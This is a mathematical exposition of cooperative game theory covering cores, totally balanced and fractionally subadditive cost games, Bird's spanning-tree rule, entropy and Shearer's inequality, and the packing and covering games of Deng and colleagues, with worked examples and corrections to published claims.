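The difficult step was to show that the rule allows every core division in two-player games. The axioms already exclude divisions outside the core, and the converse reduced game property extends the two-player result to larger games. If a two-player game is additive, its core is a single point, which the rule must allow by non-emptiness. Other two-player games have many core divisions, and non-emptiness guarantees only that the rule allows at least one of them.

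Sudhölter and Peleg derive the rest from a game with four players seated around a table. Each pair of neighbours is worth 0, any three players are worth −1, all four are worth 0, and every other coalition is worth −4. The core consists of the divisions (t, −t, t, −t) with t between −1 and 1. All the two-player reduced games are additive for each of these divisions, so the rule must allow every division in the core. If players 1 and 2 swap seats, the rule allows (t, −t, −t, t) in the new game by the same reasoning. By superadditivity, it allows (2t, −2t, 0, 0) in the sum of the two games.

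In the reduced game of this sum on players 1 and 2, each player gets −2 alone and the two get 0 together. The rule must allow (2t, −2t) in this reduced game for every t between −1 and 1, and these payoff vectors make up its entire core. Rescaling the four-player games and adding fixed amounts to the payoffs extends the argument to all other non-additive two-player games. The four-player games must be totally balanced because the axioms apply only to totally balanced games.

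None of the five axioms follows from the others. Without individual rationality, for instance, a rule could coincide with the core in every game with two or more players but allow the player in a one-player game to receive less than the game is worth.

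## The cost version: fractional subadditivity, spanning trees and entropy

When a group shares a bill instead of a profit, as with a cable network or a pooled service desk, the game assigns a cost to each coalition. Negating these costs turns a cost game into an ordinary game, so the earlier theorems hold with their inequalities reversed. Auction theorists and information theorists also use the reversed versions, often under other names.

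### Maximums of additive functions

A cost function c is *fractionally subadditive* if, for every non-empty coalition R and every balanced collection on R with weights λ,

c(R) ≤ the sum of λ(S)c(S) over the collection.

If we require this only for partitions, we get ordinary *subadditivity*: c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T) for disjoint S and T.

**Theorem.** A cost game is totally balanced exactly when it is fractionally subadditive, and exactly when it is the maximum of finitely many additive functions.

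The proof uses the game −c, which is totally balanced exactly when, for every R and every balanced collection on R, −c(R) is at least the weighted sum of the numbers −c(S). Multiplying by −1 gives fractional subadditivity of c. If −c is totally balanced, it is a minimum of additive games by Kalai and Zemel's result, so c is a maximum of additive functions. The additive function that attains the maximum at R is a core division for R.

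Suppose a taxi costs 1 and seats two passengers, so one or two passengers pay 1 in total, and three or four pay 2. With three passengers the core is empty, because the three pairs, weighted 1/2 each, cost 3/2 in total, which is less than 2. With four passengers, paying 1/2 each is in the core.

In auction theory, the players are items for sale and c(S) is the amount a bidder would pay for the bundle S. A maximum of additive functions is called *XOS*, short for "XOR of OR of singletons" (Filmus, Kawase and colleagues, 2018, *Tight Approximation for Unconstrained XOS Maximization*). Each OR adds up the item prices on one list, and the XOR takes the highest total.

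*Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) states that a game is XOS exactly when it is balanced. The taxi game for four passengers is a counterexample. It is balanced, but it is not XOS because the game restricted to any three passengers has an empty core. The condition should be "totally balanced", and the costs must also be monotone because Madiman allows only non-negative numbers in the additive functions.

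### Covers that reach outside the coalition

A cost function is *monotone* if adding players never lowers the cost. Many papers on auctions assume monotonicity and define fractional subadditivity by a stronger condition. They allow any family of coalitions with positive weights, not just balanced collections on R, as long as for each member of R the weights of the coalitions containing that member add up to at least 1. The coalitions may include players outside R.

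**Theorem.** The following are equivalent for a cost function: (a) it satisfies this stronger condition; (b) it is monotone and totally balanced; (c) it is a maximum of nonnegative additive functions.

Suppose first that c is monotone and totally balanced, and let x be a core division for R. The members of R other than i together pay at most c(R∖{i}), so i pays at least c(R) − c(R∖{i}), which is non-negative because c is monotone. If everyone outside R pays 0, a coalition S pays x(S ∩ R), which is at most c(S ∩ R) and therefore at most c(S). Doing this for every R gives non-negative additive functions whose maximum is c.

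Suppose c is such a maximum, and let p be an additive function that attains it at R. In any family that covers R, the weights of the sets containing each member of R add up to at least 1. Since p is nonnegative, p(R) is at most the weighted sum of the numbers p(S). The stronger condition follows because p(R) = c(R) and p(S) ≤ c(S) for every S.

The stronger condition implies monotonicity, because a coalition with weight 1 covers each of its subsets. It also implies total balancedness, because every balanced collection on R is one of the permitted families.

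Feige's *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive* (2007) proved the equivalence with XOS by linear programming duality and described it as a variation on the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. The appendix to *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) distinguishes the two definitions and shows that they agree for monotone functions. If every member of R has a total weight of at least 1, one can duplicate coalitions and drop players from them until each member's total weight is exactly 1 and no players outside R remain. Dropping players does not raise a monotone cost.

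### Spanning trees and Bird's rule

In a *minimum cost spanning tree game*, each player needs a connection to a common source, such as a power station. Any two locations can be linked directly at a known cost. For a coalition S, c(S) is the lowest total cost of a tree of links that connects the members of S to the source without using any other player's location.

In 1976, Charles Bird proposed a simple way to split the cost of a cheapest tree connecting all the players to the source. Each player pays for the first link on their path through the tree towards the source.

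**Theorem.** Bird's rule gives a core division.

Each link in the tree is the first link for exactly one player, so the payments add up to c(N). For a coalition S, take a cheapest tree for S alone and add the first links of all the players outside S. Every outsider can follow these links towards the source until reaching either the source or a member of S, so the combined network connects everyone. It has |S| links from the tree for S and one for each outsider, which makes n links for n + 1 locations, so it is a tree and costs at least c(N). Its cost is c(S) plus the outsiders' payments, so the members of S pay at most c(S).

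Every subgame is a spanning tree game on fewer locations, so these games are totally balanced.

Suppose the link from the source to a costs 1, the link from a to b costs 1, and the link from the source to b costs 10. Then c({a}) = 1, c({b}) = 10 and c({a, b}) = 2. Under Bird's rule each player pays 1. The game is totally balanced, but it is not monotone, because adding a to {b} lowers the cost from 10 to 2.

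The core consists of all divisions (x, 2 − x) with x between −8 and 1. One end is Bird's division, (1, 1), which is the worst for a. At the other end, (−8, 10), b pays 10, of which a receives 8 in return for access to a's location. The game is the maximum of the two additive functions given by these ends. One of the functions must contain a negative number, because a non-negative function that assigns 10 to b would assign at least 10 to the pair, whose cost is only 2.

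The example also shows why the two definitions need to be kept separate. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) allows negative numbers in its definition of XOS but characterises the class by covers that may include outsiders. This game satisfies the definition but not the characterisation, because {a, b} covers {b} and costs only 2. The characterisation is correct for monotone functions.

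A spanning tree game becomes monotone if a coalition may build through other players' locations and connect them too. A coalition's cost is then the lowest cost of any coalition that contains it, so b alone costs 2 instead of 10. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) notes that Bird's division is also in the core of this game. This is because Bird's payments are non-negative when link costs are, so a coalition S pays no more than any coalition R that contains it, and R pays at most c(R). The paper also describes Bird's rule as a run of Prim's algorithm, which starts at the source and repeatedly adds the cheapest link to a new player, who pays for it.

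Computing one minimum-cost spanning tree is therefore enough to find a core division. According to *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (2026), the core as a whole is much harder to understand. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* cites a proof that computing the nucleolus of these games is NP-hard.

### Pooling service desks

Costs can also fall as a coalition grows when firms pool their capacity. Anily (2018), in *Full characterization of the nonnegative core of some cooperative games*, studies service desks with random arrivals and random service times. Desk i receives λ(i) customers per hour on average and can serve μ(i), where μ(i) is larger than λ(i). In the standard single-server model (M/M/1), the average number of customers present, waiting or being served, is λ(i)/(μ(i) − λ(i)). A coalition merges its desks into one faster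 desk, so with λ(S) and μ(S) for the sums over its members, its cost is

c(S) = λ(S)/(μ(S) − λ(S)).

This game is totally balanced. If each desk pays its arrival rate divided by the spare capacity of the whole group, μ(N) − λ(N), the payments add up to c(N). A smaller coalition S has less spare capacity, and c(S) divides its arrival rate by that smaller number, so its desks together pay at most c(S). The same argument applies to every subgame.

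Anily works out a scheduling example with costs of the same form. In queueing terms, the example has three desks with 100, 30 and 40 arrivals per hour and service rates of 104, 36 and 50.

| Coalition | Cost | Lowest cost of any coalition containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.375 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| All | 8.5 | 8.5 |

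The proportional rule charges the desks 5, 1.5 and 2. The game is not monotone, since desk 1 costs 25 alone and all three cost 8.5 together. It is not *submodular* either. In a submodular cost game, the cost version of a convex game, a player adds no more to the cost of a coalition than to the cost of any smaller coalition inside it. But here desk 3 lowers the cost by 15 when it joins desk 1 and by only 4.5 when it joins desks 1 and 2.

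Anily's main result concerns the costs in the last column, which do form a submodular game. To find the corners of its core, take each order in which the desks might join and charge each desk the cost it adds. The corners here are (8.5, 0, 0), (4.125, 4.375, 0), (4.5, 0, 4) and (4.125, 0.375, 4). This core is exactly the part of the original core with no negative charges. Anily considers that part the most useful, because a partnership in which weak firms pay strong ones to stay may cause resentment.

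One of the general theorems in Anily's paper states that if the game in the last column is totally balanced, so is the original. This claim is too strong. Suppose a fourth passenger joins the three in the taxi example and has a free minibus that runs only when all four travel. Every coalition is part of a group that travels for 0, so the last column contains only zeros and is totally balanced. But the first three passengers still have an empty core. The theorem is correct for the core of the whole game, but proving total balancedness requires recomputing the last column for each subgame, using only coalitions inside it. This repairs the argument for service desks, because every subgame is again a pooling game.

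The maximum form is also convenient for a related scheduling game. Firms share identical machines, and a job can stop on one machine and resume on another. The earliest finishing time is the larger of the longest job's length and the total work divided by the number of machines. The longest job's length is a maximum of additive functions, each of which assigns one firm the length of its longest job and every other firm 0. The second quantity has the same form as the pooling cost. The maximum of two totally balanced cost games is totally balanced, so the scheduling game is too.

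If several products must share one production cycle on a machine, the cost of a coalition S is proportional to √(K(S)H(S)), where K(S) is its total set-up cost and H(S) its total holding cost. Anily shows that merging groups of products never lowers their total cost, and that the core is empty unless every product has the same ratio of set-up to holding cost.

### Entropy as a cost

The *entropy* H(X) of a random variable X is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that X takes and logarithms have base 2. It measures information in bits, so a fair coin has entropy 1. A variable with M possible values has entropy at most log M, and exactly log M if all the values are equally likely.

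Now let the players be random variables, and let the cost of a coalition S be the joint entropy H(S) of its variables, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record them all. When the variables depend on one another, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies.

We can find a core division by putting the variables in any order and assigning each one the information it adds to those before it. This is its *conditional entropy*, the joint entropy with the earlier variables minus the entropy of the earlier variables alone. These amounts add up to H(N). If we count only the variables in a smaller coalition S, each has the same earlier variables or fewer, so it adds at least as much information. The information added within S totals H(S), so the amounts assigned to the members of S add up to at most H(S). The same argument works for every subgame, so entropy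 is totally balanced and therefore fractionally subadditive.

For example, let X and Y be independent fair coins and let Z record whether they match. Each variable has entropy 1, each pair has entropy 2, and all three together also have entropy 2, because any two determine the third. In the order X, Y, Z the charges are 1, 1 and 0.

Entropy is submodular because H(S) + H(T) − H(S ∪ T) − H(S ∩ T) is a conditional mutual information, which is never negative (Madiman and Tetali, *Information Inequalities for Joint Distributions, with Interpretations and Applications*, 2009).

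The core of the entropy game also has a use in data compression. Suppose separate sensors record the variables repeatedly, and each must compress its own data without seeing the others'. David Slepian and Jack Wolf found which compression rates let a common receiver recover everything. Each coalition S must send at least H(N) − H(N∖S) bits per reading in total, the information that the other sensors do not supply. Madiman treats this condition as a cooperative game. Rates that add up to H(N) satisfy it exactly when no coalition T sends more than H(T) in total, so the rates that satisfy it are the core divisions. Because the core is non-empty, separate sensors need no more bits in total than a single encoder that sees all the data.

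### Shearer's inequality and triangles

**Shearer's inequality.** If every variable belongs to at least r coalitions in a list, which may contain repetitions, then r·H(N) is at most the sum of the listed coalitions' entropies.

If each coalition in the list has weight 1/r, the weights of the coalitions containing any one variable add up to at least 1. Entropy is monotone, so the stronger form of fractional subadditivity applies, and multiplying by r gives the inequality. Any other monotone, totally balanced cost game satisfies the same inequality.

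When the list contains all coalitions of size k, this is *Han's inequality*. For k between 2 and n − 1, equality holds exactly when the variables are independent, that is, when the entropy game is additive. A stronger version counts only the information that a coalition adds to the variables that come before all its members. *On Han- and Shearer-Type Information Inequalities* (Jakhar, Kurri and colleagues, 2026) shows that equality holds in this version exactly when all variables after the first are independent given the first. The core division above also proves the stronger inequality, since the charges to each coalition's members total at most the information the coalition adds.

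For three variables and the three pairs, Shearer's inequality is

2H(X, Y, Z) ≤ H(X, Y) + H(Y, Z) + H(X, Z).

It limits how many triangles a graph can have. Take a graph with E edges and T triangles, where T is at least 1. Choose a triangle and an order for its corners at random, and call the corners X, Y and Z. There are 6T equally likely outcomes, so H(X, Y, Z) = log 6T. Each pair of corners is an edge with a direction, and there are only 2E of those, so each pair has entropy at most log 2E. Therefore 2 log 6T ≤ 3 log 2E, or

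(6T)² ≤ (2E)³.

The complete graph on four vertices has six edges and four triangles, so the inequality is 24² ≤ 12³, or 576 ≤ 1,728. Equality is impossible in any graph with a triangle, because the corners of a random triangle are always different vertices and so cannot be independent. In large complete graphs the dependence is slight and the bound is nearly exact. With 100 vertices, the left side is 97% of the right.

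Ordinary subadditivity, H(X, Y, Z) ≤ H(X, Y) + H(Z), gives only the weaker bound that 6T is at most 2E times the number of vertices. Giving each of the three pairs weight one half yields a bound that doesn't depend on the number of vertices.

The same calculation applies to any finite set of points in three-dimensional space. The Loomis–Whitney inequality states that the square of the number of points is at most the product of the sizes of the set's three projections, each of which drops one coordinate. Equality holds exactly when the set is a grid, meaning all combinations of some list of values for each coordinate. Jakhar and colleagues study a sharper version, in which the size of the largest slice with a fixed first coordinate replaces the size of one projection. Equality then requires every slice to be a grid, with side lengths that are the same across slices, but the values may differ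 from slice to slice.

Their other application concerns strings of bits. Choose V strings of equal length and join two if they differ in exactly one position. Pick one of the strings, X, uniformly at random. Given all the other positions, the bit in position i is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the string with that bit flipped is also in the set, and is fully determined otherwise. The conditional entropies of the positions therefore add up to 2E/V, where E is the number of joined pairs. Shearer's inequality for the coalitions that leave out one position shows that this sum is at most H(X) = log V, so E ≤ ½V log V. The set of all strings of a given length attains the bound. Jakhar and colleagues extend the result to graphs that join two strings whenever the set of positions where they differ belongs to a chosen family.

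Not every kind of entropy has this property. The topological entropy of a cover depends on how many of its sets are needed to cover the space. *Shearer's inequality and Infimum Rule for Shannon entropy and topological entropy* (2015) gives an example in which topological entropy is subadditive but violates Shearer's inequality.

### How far subadditive functions can be from this class

Feige compares the classes using an example with three players, where every coalition of one or two players costs 1. The cost of all three can be at most 2 if the cost function is subadditive, at most 3/2 if it is fractionally subadditive, and at most 1 if it is submodular.

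The gap between the first two classes grows with the number of players. Let the players be the nonzero strings of k bits, so that n = 2^k − 1. Each such string u defines a team of the players who have a 1 in an odd number of the places where u has a 1. The cost of a coalition is the smallest number of teams that together include all its members. This cost is subadditive. Each player belongs to 2^(k−1) teams, so giving every team weight 1/2^(k−1) produces a balanced collection with a total cost below 2. But any k − 1 teams leave out at least one player, because k − 1 linear equations in k bits always have a nonzero solution. The cost of all the players is therefore k. With 1,023 players, this cost is 10, but charges that no coalition would reject recover less than 2.

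No monotone subadditive function is much worse than this, because an XOS function can approximate any subadditive function to within a factor of order log n, by a theorem that Gupta and colleagues cite.

*q-Partitioning Valuations* (Bangachev and Weinberg, 2023) defines a chain of classes of monotone cost functions between the subadditive and the fractionally subadditive ones. A cost function is *q-partitioning* if, whenever a coalition is divided into at most q parts and each part acts as a single player, the resulting game has a non-empty core. With q = 2 this is subadditivity, and with q = n it is fractional subadditivity. All the classes in between are different. If every coalition except the grand coalition costs 1, the grand coalition can cost at most q/(q − 1) in a q-partitioning game, because when the players are divided into q parts, the q coalitions that each leave out one part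 form a balanced collection with weights 1/(q − 1).

Neighbouring classes are close, in the sense that a q-partitioning game with q + 1 cities has charges that recover at least 1 − 1/q of the total cost without overcharging any group of cities. The paper's formal theorem swaps the two classes, which would make the result trivial, but the introduction gives the correct order.

The distinction matters in auctions. Feige solves a linear program that allows bidders fractional shares of items, then converts the solution into an allocation of whole items. For fractionally subadditive bidders, this allocation is worth on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the fractional optimum. For subadditive bidders the guarantee is 50%, and neither figure can be improved with this linear program. Bangachev and Weinberg study auctions that post a fixed price for each item. For q-partitioning bidders and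 m items, they guarantee a fraction of order log log q / log log m of the best possible value. This fraction is constant at the fractionally subadditive end and shrinks slowly towards the subadditive end.

Replacing additive functions with monotone submodular ones does not enlarge the class. *Submodular and strongly submodular functions and diversities* (2026) proves that the maximums of monotone submodular functions are again the XOS functions. Each monotone submodular function is itself a maximum of additive functions, so a maximum of such functions is also a maximum of additive functions.

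### Learning costs from a few queries

For large n, there are too many coalitions to list all their costs, and Feige gives an example in which querying the values of only a few bundles reveals almost nothing. A set T of √m items is hidden among m items, and the value of a non-empty bundle S is the larger of |S|/√m + m^(1/3) and the number of items of T in S. This function is XOS. With a million items, T contains 1,000 and is worth 1,000, while a random bundle of the same size is worth about 101. A query gives information about T only if the bundle contains about 100 more items of T than expected by chance. This is so rare that even polynomially many queries in m almost certainly reveal nothing about T.

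The difficulty affects incentives as well as optimisation. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies payment rules for people whose joint output is an XOS function. No rule that uses polynomially many queries can guarantee that the worst equilibrium is worth more than about 1/√n of the best outcome.

Finding the most valuable set can be hard even when the function is the maximum of only a few additive functions, if those additive functions are hidden. Filmus and colleagues, who allow negative numbers, show how to do it for two additive functions with a number of queries proportional to n. With three, every exact method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

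Černý and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that no deterministic method with polynomially many queries can approximate every subadditive function to within a factor much smaller than n. They ask the more modest question of which coalitions to query when only a few queries are allowed and one has a rough idea of which functions are likely. The known costs put an upper and a lower limit on each unknown cost, and the aim is to shrink the total gap between these limits. Fractional subadditivity can tighten the upper limit. In Feige's three-player comparison, it lowers the limit from 2 to 3/2.

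In experiments with five players, choosing each query greedily did almost as well as an exhaustive search over sets of queries, and took one minute instead of 43 hours. With ten players, the greedy method took 20 hours but beat random choice and a reinforcement learning method. Random queries also did fairly well, which Černý and colleagues attribute to the regular structure of the test functions. The experiments do not measure the benefit of fractional covers, because they used the limits for monotone subadditive functions even on randomly generated XOS functions.

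## Packing and covering games: when an integer optimum gives a core

An assignment game has a nonempty core because trading fractions of houses never raises the total gain. The same reasoning works for many other games in which coalitions choose whole items from a list. The items are tasks that compete for the same players in a *packing game*, and services that several players can share in a *covering game*. A matrix of zeros and ones defines one game of each kind, and the two differ in what happens when players leave.

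### Two games from one matrix

Let the rows of the matrix be workers and the columns be projects. An entry is 1 if the project needs that worker and 0 otherwise. Every project needs at least one worker, and the workers it needs form its *block*.

In the packing game, the players are the workers. Each project needs every worker in its block, and nobody can work on two projects at once, so the worth v(S) of a coalition S is the largest number of disjoint blocks inside S.

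In the covering game, the players are the projects. Suppose each project must have one of its workers at a meeting. Sending a worker costs 1, and a worker can represent all their projects. For a set T of projects, the cost c(T) is the smallest number of workers who can represent them all.

For example, take four workers and three projects:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
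| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The workers can carry out P and R at the same time, so the packing game's total is 2. Workers b and c together represent all three projects, so the covering game's total is also 2.

Escalante, Leoni and Nasini (2012), in *A Graph Theoretical Model for the Total Balancedness of Combinatorial Games*, arrange the matrix this way, while Deng and colleagues put the packing players in the columns. The theorems of Deng and colleagues are stated below with rows and columns exchanged to match the table.

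More generally, project j can earn p(j) > 0 and sending worker i can cost d(i) > 0. Coalitions then maximise total earnings or minimise total cost.

### The integer-optimum theorem

The linear program for the packing game allows fractional projects. It has a number z(j) ≥ 0 for each project:

maximise the sum of p(j)z(j), where for each worker the numbers z(j) of the projects that need that worker add up to at most 1.

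Its dual has a payoff x(i) ≥ 0 for each worker:

minimise the sum of x(i), where the block of each project j receives at least p(j).

For the covering game, the linear program allows fractional workers:

minimise the sum of d(i)x(i), where the numbers x(i) in each project's block add up to at least 1.

Its dual maximises the sum of charges z(j) ≥ 0, one for each project j, subject to the constraint that the charges for each worker i's projects add up to at most d(i).

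**Theorem (Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi).** The core of a packing or covering game is non-empty exactly when its linear program has an optimal solution in whole numbers. The core is then the set of optimal dual solutions.

Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi apply the theorem to several network problems in *Optimization Games on Graphs*. To prove the theorem for packing games, let x be a core division. No worker receives less than 0, and the block for project j receives at least p(j), because its members can carry out the project alone. So x satisfies the dual constraints, and its total v(N) is at least the dual minimum. By strong duality, this minimum equals the fractional optimum, which is at least v(N) because the linear program also allows whole projects. The three numbers are therefore equal, so a best choice of whole projects is optimal in the linear program, and x is optimal in the dual.

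Conversely, suppose the linear program has an optimal solution in whole numbers. This solution is a set of projects with disjoint blocks, so the fractional optimum equals v(N). Any optimal dual solution is then a core division by the same argument as for assignment games, with blocks in place of seller–buyer pairs.

The proof for covering games is the same with the inequalities reversed. Core charges are non-negative because adding projects never lowers the cost, and the charges to worker i's projects total at most d(i) because worker i can represent them all.

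In the example, the packing core consists of the divisions with x(a) + x(b) = 1, x(c) + x(d) = 1 and x(b) + x(c) ≥ 1. The only division in the covering core charges 1 to P, 0 to Q and 1 to R. This is because worker b's projects together pay at most 1, and so do worker c's. Q belongs to both pairs, so adding the two limits shows that the payments of P and R plus twice the payment of Q are at most 2. The three payments must total 2, so Q pays 0.

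The theorem replaces one condition per coalition with one condition per block, although there may still be many blocks. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the players own the arcs of a one-way network, and a block is a set of arcs forming a tree that leads from a fixed point r to every other point. A coalition's worth is the number of such trees it can build without using an arc twice, for example to broadcast several signals from r. Jack Edmonds proved that the largest number of these trees equals the smallest number of arcs leaving any set of points that contains r but not every point. Giving 1 to each arc in a smallest such set of leaving arcs, and 0 to every other arc, is therefore a core division. Deleting arcs leaves a game of the same kind, so the game is totally balanced.

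### Vertex cover games

If every project needs exactly two workers, the workers are the vertices of a graph and the projects are its edges. The packing game is then the matching game. The covering game is the *vertex cover game*, in which the players are the edges and a coalition's cost is the smallest number of vertices that touch all its edges. A core division charges the edges at each vertex at most 1 in total.

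**Theorem.** The core of a vertex cover game is non-empty exactly when the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest vertex cover has vertices.

If a largest matching has as many edges as a smallest vertex cover has vertices, charging 1 to each edge of the matching and 0 to every other edge gives a core division. Conversely, if the core is non-empty, a smallest vertex cover is also an optimal fractional cover, and any core division is an optimal solution of the dual, a fractional matching. By complementary slackness, every edge with a positive charge has exactly one end in the cover. These edges form a bipartite graph, where no fractional matching is larger than a largest matching, so some matching has as many edges as the cover has vertices.

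A graph has the *Kőnig property* if the two numbers are equal. The name comes from Kőnig's theorem that every bipartite graph has this property. Finding a smallest vertex cover in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but Deng and colleagues show that one can test in polynomial time whether the core is empty.

The vertex cover game is totally balanced exactly when the graph is bipartite. Covering the edges of a cycle of length 2k + 1 takes k + 1 vertices, but putting weight 1/2 on each vertex gives a fractional cover of total weight k + 1/2, so the subgame on an odd cycle has an empty core. If the graph has no odd cycle, every set of edges forms a bipartite graph, so every subgame has a nonempty core.

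Fang, Kong and Zhao, in *Core Stability of Vertex Cover Games*, prove that a non-empty core is a stable set exactly when every edge belongs to some largest matching. The example with projects P, Q and R fails this condition, because the only largest matching consists of P and R. The core division is (1, 0, 1), and it does not dominate (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is outside the core. Only Q prefers the core division, where it would pay 0, and Q cannot obtain this alone because its own cost is 1.

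### Total balancedness is easier to inherit in one direction

From here until the discussion of nonlinear objectives, every project earns 1 and every worker costs 1 to send. The packing and covering linear programs are then each other's duals, so they have the same optimal value. For any family T of projects,

the most disjoint blocks in T ≤ the fractional optimum for T ≤ the fewest workers representing all of T.

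The integer-optimum theorem implies that the packing game has a nonempty core when the first inequality holds with equality, and that the covering game has one when the second does.

The two games have different subgames. In the covering game, any projects can leave, so T can be any family. In the packing game, workers leave, and a worker's departure ends all of their projects, so the projects available to a coalition S are exactly those whose blocks lie inside S.

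**Theorem (Deng, Ibaraki, Nagamochi and Zang).** If the covering game is totally balanced, so is the packing game. If the packing game is totally balanced, the covering game has a non-empty core but need not be totally balanced.

Suppose first that the covering game is totally balanced. We show by induction on the number of projects that a family T with cost k contains k disjoint blocks.

- If we can leave out some project and the cost stays at k, the remaining projects include k disjoint blocks by induction.
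- Otherwise, leaving out any project j lowers the cost to k − 1. It cannot fall further, because one extra worker can represent j. A core division for T charges the other projects at most k − 1, so j pays at least 1. This holds for every project in T, but the projects of any one worker pay at most 1 together. No worker therefore has two projects in T, so all the blocks are disjoint. Each project then needs its own representative, so there are k of them.

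Take any coalition S of workers, and let T be the family of all projects whose blocks lie inside S. The three numbers in the chain of inequalities are equal for T, so the packing subgame on S has a nonempty core. Deng and colleagues prove this half with a longer analysis of three cases.

For the other half, suppose the packing game is totally balanced, with v(N) = k ≥ 1. We show by induction on the number of workers that k workers can represent every project. Choose k disjoint blocks, and let B, with m members, be one of them. If a member of B leaves, the remaining workers can still complete at least k − 1 projects.

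B has a member without whom the other workers can form only k − 1 disjoint blocks. Otherwise, for each of the m members of B, there would be k disjoint blocks that avoid that member. We take these m collections of k blocks, add B itself, and give every block weight 1/m each time it occurs. A worker in B belongs to B and to at most one block in each of the m − 1 collections that weren't chosen to avoid that worker. A worker outside B belongs to at most one block in each of the m collections. So no worker has a total weight above 1, but the total value is k + 1/m, which is impossible because the fractional optimum is k.

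So there is a worker in B whose removal lowers the total to k − 1. By induction, k − 1 of the other workers represent every project that does not need this worker. Adding this worker gives k representatives for all the projects, so the covering game has a core.

Escalante and colleagues restate total balancedness as an equality between the outer two numbers in the chain:

- The covering game is totally balanced exactly when, for every family of projects, the most disjoint blocks equals the fewest workers representing the family.
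- The packing game is totally balanced exactly when the same is true for every family consisting of all projects inside some coalition of workers.

The second condition checks fewer families, which is why it does not imply the first.

### Where the implications stop

Four small examples show that the theorem cannot be strengthened in the obvious ways:

| Workers and projects | Most disjoint blocks | Fractional optimum | Fewest representatives |
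|---|---|---|---|
| Four workers, one project for each pair | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Six workers and four projects, with one worker for each pair of projects | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three workers, one project for each worker and each pair | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The same three workers, with only the pair projects | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |

The first row is the complete graph on four vertices. Two pairs can work at once, and paying each worker 1/2 gives a core division of the matching game. But the vertex cover game has an empty core. Its total cost is 3, since leaving two vertices out of the cover would leave the edge between them uncovered. The edges at each vertex can together pay at most 1, because that vertex covers them all. Adding these payments over the four vertices gives at most 4 and counts every edge twice, so the edges can pay at most 2 in total.

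So the covering game can have an empty core even when the packing game has a nonempty one. The matching game on this graph is not totally balanced, because its three-player subgames have empty cores.

In the second row, workers and projects exchange roles. Two workers with no project in common can represent all four projects, and charging each project 1/2 gives a core division of the covering game. In the packing game, any two projects share a worker, so only one can go ahead. Running all four at half strength would earn 2, compared with 1 for a single project, so the packing core is empty.

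In the third row, each worker can complete a project alone. A coalition's worth is its number of members, so the packing game is additive and totally balanced. The covering game has a core division that charges 1 to each single-worker project and 0 to each pair project. But if only the three pair projects remain, any two can share a representative, while all three need two. This is the taxi game for three passengers, whose core is empty.

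Deng and colleagues describe a similar example in networks, the *minimum cut game*, in which the players are the routes from s to t and a coalition's cost is the smallest number of arcs that meet all its routes. The corresponding packing game is the flow game in which every arc has capacity 1 and a separate owner. This flow game is totally balanced, so the minimum cut game has a nonempty core.

It need not be totally balanced, however. Consider a network containing these three routes:

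- s → 1 → 2 → 3 → t
- s → 1 → 4 → t
- s → 2 → 3 → 4 → t

The first two routes share the arc s → 1, the first and third share 2 → 3, and the last two share 4 → t. No arc belongs to all three. Each pair of routes costs 1 and the three together cost 2, so the subgame on these routes has an empty core.

### Why totally balanced packing games resist description

A 2000 paper by Deng, W. Zang and colleagues left open the problem of describing all totally balanced packing and covering games. For covering games, a description can list forbidden patterns of projects, because any pattern that gives an empty core rules out total balancedness whatever other projects exist. Perfect matrices provide such a description and a fast test.

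No list of forbidden patterns of projects can describe totally balanced packing games. If we add a single-worker project for each worker to any collection of projects, the new packing game is additive, because each coalition's worth is its number of members. Every pattern of projects therefore occurs in some totally balanced packing game. Whether a pattern prevents a game from being totally balanced depends on whether removing some workers can end all the other projects while keeping the pattern intact.

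Suppose every project that needs worker A also needs worker B. A is then redundant in the covering game, because B can represent any project that A can. But A can still matter in the packing game, because A's departure may end one project without affecting B's other projects. Removing A's row from the matrix eliminates this possibility, so it can turn a game that is not totally balanced into one that is.

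### Edge-perfect graphs

Suppose every worker belongs to exactly two projects. We can then draw the projects as vertices and the workers as edges, the reverse of matching games. A coalition can complete a set of projects if it includes all their workers and no two of the projects share a worker. The vertices for these projects have no edges between them, so they form an *independent set*, and the packing game is called an *independent set game*.

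When a worker leaves, both of their projects end. In the graph, this deletes both ends of the worker's edge and every edge that meets them. A graph is *edge-perfect* if it has the Kőnig property and keeps it after any such deletions.

**Theorem (Escalante, Leoni and Nasini).** Suppose every worker belongs to at least two projects, and let G be the graph whose vertices are the projects, with an edge between any two that share a worker. If G is edge-perfect, the packing game is totally balanced. The converse also holds if every worker belongs to exactly two projects.

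The Kőnig property appears because the vertices outside an independent set form a vertex cover, so the sizes of the largest independent set and the smallest vertex cover add up to the number of vertices. The optimal values of the fractional versions add up to the same number, so allowing fractions improves the optimum in one problem exactly when it does in the other. The independent set game on a graph therefore has a nonempty core exactly when the vertex cover game on that graph has one. The theorem applies this condition to each subgame.

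Every bipartite graph is edge-perfect, since deleting vertices leaves it bipartite. The smallest example that is not bipartite is the *paw*, a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 with a fourth vertex joined only to 3. Its independent set game has four workers, 12, 13, 23 and 34, each named after their two projects. They can complete projects 1 and 4 together, and the only core division pays 1 to worker 12 and 1 to worker 34. Removing workers can never leave just projects 1, 2 and 3, for which the core would be empty, because project 4 ends only if worker 34 leaves, and that also ends project 3.

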